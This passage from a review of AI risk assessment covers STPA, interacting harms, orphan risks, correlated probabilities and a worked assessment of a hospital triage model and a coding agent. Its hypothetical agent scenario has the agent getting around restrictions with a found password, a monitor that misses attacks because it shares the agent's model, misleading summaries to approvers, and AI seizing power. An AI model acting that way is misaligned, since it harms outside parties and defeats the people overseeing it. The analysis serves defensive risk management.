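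The analysts first name the *loss* they want to prevent, a collision, and the hazard that could lead to it, a car on the tracks when a train arrives. Next they map who or what controls what. Sensors detect trains, a computer lowers and raises the barrier, and drivers watch the lights and control their cars. In the third stage, they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe in four ways. For "lower the barrier", the answers might be:

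| How the command could be unsafe | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The road stays open as a train arrives |
| Giving it causes the danger | The barrier comes down while a car is stuck in a queue, and traps it on the tracks |
| It comes at the wrong time | The barrier comes down only a second before the train |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The barrier rises before a second train has passed, or stays down so long that drivers steer around it |

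Finally, they look for the causes. The barrier may stay down too long because the sensor is far enough up the line to give warning of an express train, and a slow freight train takes eight minutes to cover the same distance. The sensor, the computer and the barrier all work as designed, so failure rates for the parts would not reveal the danger. A sensor that also measured speed would fix the problem.

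The method suits AI because analysts can apply it to the people and software around a model without understanding the model's inner workings. For the coding agent, analysts could examine the command an engineer gives by approving an action. The engineer might approve a harmful action because the agent gave a misleading summary, or approve it after the agent had already acted. Mylius applies the method to an AI company's defences against an agent that might leak its code. That analysis counts only losses to the company, though a full one could include losses to others.

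STPA has some track record with software. Mylius reports that Google tried using it to analyse the reliability of one of its services, in a pilot study published in 2021. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged that finding them at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made that judgement after the incidents, when it was easier to see which defects mattered.

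STPA produces a list of ways a system can fail, without their likelihoods, so it identifies risks but does not analyze or evaluate them. A railway that could afford only one improvement would still have to find out how often drivers steer around the barrier and how often traffic backs up across the tracks. The list can also be long, since a system with 25 commands has 100 entries to consider before anyone looks for causes.

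## Joining the parts into one assessment, worked on two systems

STPA does not estimate likelihoods and SaferAI's model covers only cyberattacks, so an organisation that wants a complete assessment has to combine methods. People often call the result *holistic*, which is vague unless defined. It should mean that the assessment includes risks outside every participant's job, accounts for how risks affect one another, and reports deaths, financial losses and harm to rights separately instead of merging them into one score.

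### Harms that make one another worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that several AI harms could together cause an existential catastrophe that none of them would cause alone. The argument has three parts: AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment; these harms interact, so their combined effect is much worse than the sum of the individual harms; and this combined effect is bad enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

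Kasirzadeh made a related case with a story set in 2040. Bales identifies a general mechanism, the weakening of society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which weakens the state. Constant emergencies use up staff and money, as COVID did when it left British hospitals with little to spare. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what the problem is.

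Suppose, using invented figures, that a cyberattack on hospitals and a disease outbreak each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If only one happens, the health service can cope and 100 people die, but if both happen, it can't cope and 1,000 die.

| What the assessor assumes | Chance of both | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| The emergencies never affect each other, so their separate totals can be added | Ignored | 20 |
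| They are unrelated, but the health service can handle only one | 1% | 28 |
| They also share a cause, so they often come together | 5% | 60 |

The estimate triples although neither emergency has become more likely. Two separate assessments, each of them correct, would still add up to 20.

Bales describes three routes from a weakened society to a permanent catastrophe. A few people, companies or states might gain lasting control. People might hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that they can't take the decisions back, leaving those systems to pursue measurable targets such as economic output instead of human wellbeing. Or AI systems might seize power from a society that could have stopped them if it had not been weakened.

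The claim that AI causes several harms is the easiest to accept, though their size is uncertain. Bales notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far. The claim about interactions is plausible but one-sided, because he sets aside interactions that reduce harm. A dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other accidents, and AI might make governments better at their work. An assessor has to look for interactions that reduce harm as well as those that increase it to know whether the total harm is above or below the sum of the individual harms.

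The step to catastrophe is the weakest, because society might recover, as it might in Kasirzadeh's story. The argument also relies on weak states in some places, where unrest prevents a response, and on very strong states in others, where autocrats use AI to stay in power. Bales replies that some states could weaken while others strengthen, or that a weak state could fall to a coup and become a strong one. That is possible, but then neither a rise nor a fall in state capacity would count against the argument.

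Bales calls the three routes speculative and gives no probabilities. He claims only that they are plausible enough to deserve more study, and his argument supports that claim. Assessors can apply it by asking, for any two risks, whether harm from one would use up the people, money or trust needed to deal with the other.

### Risks that nobody owns

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) points out that most government institutions deal with one sector or policy area, while AI risks cut across them. Companies leave gaps too. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Maynard (2026) compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He calls important risks that the companies' own frameworks leave out *orphan risks*.

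Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks a company continues to cover: whether the company can measure the risk, whether the harm is severe enough, whether anyone can audit the work, and how much managing the risk would disadvantage the company against its competitors. Persuasion is his main example. After OpenAI stopped tracking it in 2025, the company had no published thresholds for persuasion, no advance commitments and no dated public record of how its thinking changed. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown by May 2026, when legal requirements led OpenAI to cover the subject again. He uses the term *safety differential* for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it.

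Public documents show what companies have committed to, which may differ from what their staff do. A company can also have a good reason to drop a risk if somebody else has taken it on, so it helps to ask who would have to act if the risk got worse. If nobody can give a name, the risk is an orphan. Maynard built his paper on an earlier version that he produced with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which is one of the four companies. But the documents are public, so anyone can check the comparison.

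Gaps also open between organisations. One company may train a model, another build a product on it, and a third connect the product to a hospital's records. Ziosi and colleagues found that standards call for each organisation to define its role but offer little guidance on where to draw the boundaries. There is no standard way to record what a system depends on or who is responsible where two companies' parts meet. They name regulators, developers, supply-chain experts and standards bodies as the people to solve this, but each group may wait for the others to act.

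The review sorts open problems into three types because they need different remedies. In the first, scientists don't yet agree, and more research may help. In the second, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, such as when they use capability thresholds instead of limits on risk. In the third, people agree on what to do but organisations don't do it. Listing foreseeable misuse belongs to the third type, so a rule requiring it would probably achieve more than another paper about why it matters.

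Even a risk with an owner can grow unnoticed if the owner keeps changing the baseline. Suppose a developer compares each model only with the one before and accepts any increase in risk below 10%. If each release raises the risk by 8%, the developer will approve every release, and the risk will double after nine. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. An assessor can prevent it by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline.

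### Why the probabilities cannot be added

Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 risks. Eighteen times 10% is 180%, which is impossible, so simple addition is clearly wrong. If the risks were unrelated and each exactly 10%, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

But AI risks may well share causes. A race between developers, for instance, might weaken many companies' safeguards in the same year. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a race, and each risk has a 91% chance of happening if the race occurs and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the combined figures are very different.

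| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 85% | About 1 in 500,000 |
| Mostly due to the race | 25% | 10% |
| All happen together or not at all | 10% | 10% |

A shared cause makes it less likely that anything goes wrong but far more likely that a great deal goes wrong at once. If some of the risks tended to rule each other out, the chance of at least one could exceed 85%. Combining such estimates without saying how the risks are related therefore leaves out the most important assumption. The last column matters especially if Bales is right that several harms together are much worse than their sum.

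*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem. Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But the number of possible links between inputs grows quickly, from ten pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten. Each link needs its own estimate, and if these estimates are very uncertain, including them can make the result worse. This is a good reason to prefer a small risk model with a few well-chosen links.

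Touzet and colleagues describe two tools for this. In a *Bayesian network*, the assessor draws each event as a point, draws arrows from causes to effects, and estimates how likely each event is given its causes. The race in the table is a very small network, with one cause and 18 effects. A *copula* is a formula that joins separate estimates based on how strongly they move together, without representing why they do. It suits an assessor who has seen two safeguards fail on the same days but doesn't know the reason. Ordinary Bayesian networks can't represent loops, such as disinformation increasing unrest, which then increases disinformation, so they are a poor fit for some of the interactions Bales describes.

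Workshop participants also suggested that many current assessments give a lower bound on total risk, because nobody can model every scenario. That is true only if the estimates for the modelled scenarios aren't too high, which is hard to know. A partial total may still be enough to compare two safeguards, but Jackson and colleagues recommend cautious assumptions and upper estimates for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release.

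Jackson and co-authors also expect assessors to need several models of the same risk, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. If one model predicts $10 million in damage and another $200 million, but a filter prevents more damage than staff training in both, the company can buy the filter without settling which estimate is right. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share data or experts. Some of the co-authors designed SaferAI's and CARMA's methods, so their call for more modelling is unsurprising, but they are open about how little of it anyone has validated.

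### Absolute limits alongside probabilities

Some harms are so severe that many people would not accept them for any benefit. Touzet and colleagues propose absolute limits for these and probabilities for everything else. They found some combination of the two in all five fields they reviewed: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines.

A nuclear plant must be able to survive a fixed list of accidents, such as a break in a major coolant pipe, even if a safety system fails at the same moment. Engineers compare the fuel temperature and radiation dose with set limits, and the plant must stay within them however rare the accident is. Probabilistic assessment then covers thousands of other sequences of events. Similarly, an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies submarines only on evidence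 that others can verify, such as measurements and tests, and not on probability estimates.

Touzet and colleagues say that the probability of the most severe AI risks must be zero. No test can establish that, and the other industries don't achieve it either. Passing shows that a plant can survive the accidents on the list, and SUBSAFE aims for "maximum reasonable assurance".

Even this weaker kind of guarantee is hard to give for AI. Nobody can list every possible accident for a general-purpose system, models sometimes find ways around rules, and developers can't safely test a real loss of control. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

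Until such systems exist, absolute limits work better on what an AI system can access than on how it behaves. A hospital can check that a program has no command for discharging patients, but not that it will never misjudge one. Limits on access can also fail, as OpenAI's did in September, so the assessor should still estimate the chance of failure. The limit is absolute because nobody may waive it in exchange for some benefit. If an agent must never change its own permissions, a manager may not approve an exception to save $3 million.

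### The procedure

These eight steps combine the parts of the earlier methods that work.

| Step | What the assessors write down | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the system and the period | Version, tools, users, place of use, dates | Developer for the AI, deployer for the place of use |
| 2. List hazards and threats separately | What could cause harm, and who might want to | Developer for hazards, government for threats |
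| 3. Build scenarios | Every step from the first event to the harm | Developer and deployer |
| 4. Estimate likelihood and severity | Ranges, and the risk without the AI | Developer, using the deployer's records |
| 5. Check interactions | Shared causes, and harms that use up the same staff or money | Deployer inside its organisation, government across organisations |
| 6. Compare with thresholds | Absolute limits first, then probabilities | Government sets limits for risks to the public; developer and deployer apply them |
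| 7. Assign an owner | A named person with the power to act | Whoever controls the safeguard; government for what is left over |
| 8. Set triggers for reassessment | An event, and what happens when it occurs | Developer and deployer |

As ISO advises, the people who set the limits for step 6 should do so at the start, before they see the estimates.

### Two systems, steps 1 to 4

All the figures for these two systems are invented.

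A hospital uses a *triage model*, a narrow AI system that reads each emergency patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and nurse's notes and marks the patient "urgent" or "can wait". The second system is a general-purpose agent that reads email, edits files and runs commands for 5,000 organisations, including 30 hospitals. Both assessments cover events within one year, and the assessors count the consequences of each event for as long as they last. The agent's developer makes a separate ten-year assessment of the models that will replace the agent.

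For the triage model, the hazards include its tendency to underrate infections in patients without a fever, and the chance that nurses come to trust it too much. The main threat is criminals who lock the hospital's computers, as happened in the WannaCry attack, which Bales cites and which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. For the agent, the hazards include deleting the wrong files and getting around restrictions to finish a task. The threats include criminals who plant instructions for it to follow and customers who use it for fraud. Listing hazards and threats separately helps at the next steps, because better security doesn't stop the triage model from misjudging a patient.

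According to Touzet and colleagues, a complete scenario states what starts it, the conditions it needs, the events in order, where a safeguard might stop it, and the final harm.

| Part of the scenario | Triage model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | An 84-year-old woman arrives with a serious infection but no fever | A customer asks for data that the agent's account can't open |
| Conditions | The department is full, and the nurse's notes are short | The agent can run commands and use the internet |
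| Events | The model marks her "can wait", and the infection spreads for three hours | The agent finds a password in an old file, logs in to a supplier's system and copies the data |
| Possible safeguard | A nurse looks at her again | A monitor notices the login and cuts the connection |
| Harm | She dies | The supplier pays for the clean-up, and strangers' data are exposed |

The hospital sees 1,000 patients a year with infections this serious. In a trial on old records, the model marked 4% of them "can wait". In a separate exercise, nurses caught three quarters of the errors that the assessors had planted. At those rates, 10 patients a year wait too long, and if the delay kills one in ten, one dies. The estimate ranges from about 0.2 to 5 deaths a year if the model misses 3% to 6% of these patients, nurses catch 60% to 85% of the errors, and the delay kills 5% to 20% of those who wait too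 long. Before the hospital had the model, nurses working alone delayed about 15 such patients a year, with 1.5 deaths, so the model seems to save a life every two years.

The agent's developer has few break-ins to count, so it counts near misses. In 200,000 closely watched runs, the agent tried to get around a restriction four times. At 20 million runs a year, that would be 400 attempts. If the monitor stops 99% of them, four will succeed, and at $500,000 each they will cost $2 million. Because the measured rate is based on only four attempts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from a quarter to two and a half times as high, which gives a range of about one to ten break-ins a year.

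### Step 5 changes both answers

The hospital's estimate assumes that the model's errors and the nurses' checks are unrelated, but both the model and the nurses do worse when the department is full, as it is for a fifth of patients. The nurses' notes are shorter then, so the model misses 10% of serious infections, and the nurses are rushed, so they catch only 35% of its errors. At quieter times the model misses 2.5% and the nurses catch 85%. On average the model still misses 4% and the nurses still catch 75%, but 16 patients now wait too long instead of 10, 13 of them at busy times. Based on the averages alone, the hospital would have approved the model to save lives, but the expected number of deaths rises to 1.6, slightly more than when nurses worked alone.

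The agent's monitor has a similar weakness, because it runs on the same AI model as the agent. A login that looks reasonable to one may look reasonable to the other. If the monitor stops only 90% of real attempts, there will be 40 break-ins a year instead of four. The developer decides to rebuild the monitor on a different model.

The two systems also affect each other. The 30 hospitals let the agent maintain their triage software. If a faulty update made the agent disable that software at one hospital, ambulances could go elsewhere, and the assessors would expect 0.2 deaths. But an update reaches all 30 hospitals on the same night. A faulty one would leave nowhere else to send the ambulances, so the assessors expect three deaths at each hospital, or 90 in total, compared with six if they added up 30 single-hospital estimates. They put the chance of this at 0.5% a year, with a range from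 0.1% to 2%. No hospital would find this scenario by assessing only itself, and the developer might not know that its customers depend on one another.

### Steps 6 to 8, and a result without a total

The assessment starts with the absolute limits. The triage program must have no command for sending a patient home, and the agent must not be able to change its own permissions. Engineers check the software and the accounts, and both systems pass.

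The hospital's other limit is that a new system must be at least as good as the one it replaces, a principle from European transport regulation that Ziosi and colleagues describe. The hospital applies it to total expected deaths and to expected deaths in each age group. The model fails on both. It leads to 1.6 expected deaths, compared with 1.5 when nurses worked alone, and 1.2 of them are among patients over 80, compared with 0.6 before. The hospital then has a nurse recheck every patient over 70 after half an hour of waiting. In a second assessment, six patients are delayed and expected deaths fall to 0.6, with 0.3 among the over-80s, so the model passes. But if the hospital takes that nurse from another ward, it moves some of the risk there and should assess that ward too.

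The government's limit for the agent is a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten or more people. The estimated chance of the hospital failure is 1 in 200, well above the limit. The developer proposes to update one hospital at a time, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 2,000, with a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The best estimate is below the limit, but the upper end of the range is above it. Because this is a decision about a threshold, the assessment uses the upper end, and the agent may not maintain clinical software until a trial has narrowed the range. It can go on answering the hospitals' email.

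The results go into a table like this one, which shows the hospital failure as it would be if the agent got its permission back.

| Harm | Best estimate | Range | Main evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients die after the triage model delays them | 0.6 deaths a year, against 1.5 without the model | 0.1 to 3 | Hospital records and trials | The hospital's medical director |
| The agent breaks into outside systems | 4 break-ins and $2 million a year | 1 to 40 break-ins | Near misses | The developer's head of security |
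| Thirty hospitals lose triage software at once | 0.05% a year, with 90 deaths | 0.01% to 0.2% | Expert judgement | The health ministry |
| Nurses lose the skill of sorting patients unaided | None yet | Unknown | A yearly exercise with the software off | The health ministry |
| A later model escapes human control within ten years | None | 0.01% to 5% | Laboratory experiments and argument | The government's AI institute |

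Putting a price on a death would turn part of this into one number, but the result would depend heavily on the price chosen. At about $10 million per death, the rate that most of CARMA's severity scale implies, 90 deaths count as $900 million. At $100,000, the lowest rate in Saeri and colleagues' survey, they count as $9 million. A single number would also combine an estimate based on patient records with a range based mostly on argument.

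The loss of the nurses' skills is an orphan risk. It is slow, hard to measure and nobody's fault, so it would fail most of Maynard's filters. It also makes the hospital failure worse, because nurses who have forgotten how to sort patients can't take over when the software stops. The assessors leave the estimate blank but still name an owner for the risk and a way to find out more.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that new evidence should trigger an update, and that a fixed schedule alone is not enough. The hospital reassesses the triage model after any change to the software, and also if three or more patients with serious infections wait too long in one month. The hospital expects six such delays a year, so three or more in a month would happen by chance only about once in six years, and probably means that something has changed. The developer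 reassesses the agent when it replaces the underlying model, adds a tool or finds that the rate of near misses has doubled. The Federation of American Scientists advises governments to tie warning signs to decision points, and that advice applies here too. If near misses double, for instance, the developer cuts off the agent's internet access until the new assessment is finished.

### Who can see enough to do this

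Touzet and colleagues outline a division of work in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits the regulators set in advance. The EU's Code of Practice instead lets developers choose their own limits. The outline omits deployers, and the triage model shows why they should be included. Its developer could have measured the 4% miss rate, but only the hospital could find out what happens to the nurses' checks on a busy night.

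A small clinic can't do all this for every program it buys. It could take the developer's scenarios and test only the assumptions that depend on local conditions, such as how often its staff overrule the software. The developer would have to write those assumptions down. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping such a record for every input, with the evidence behind it.

Governments have to look across organisations, because no company sees all the hospitals, power stations and banks that rely on the same AI model. They need technical staff for this, and the Federation of American Scientists treats such staff as the foundation for its other recommendations. They also need information that companies may not want to give. Workshop participants suggested sharing general findings widely and sharing detailed attack scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. They added that no organisation should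 help a developer with its work and later audit it. Some proposed an independent body to collect reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation, which began because airlines and others hesitated to report directly to the regulator.

Legal liability may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. A developer that reports the 30-hospital scenario before it has a remedy gives lawyers a document to use against it if the accident happens, while a developer that never looks for the scenario has no such document. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith. The protection would have to cover only the disclosure, not the accident. Otherwise, a company could report a danger, do nothing about it and escape responsibility for the deaths.
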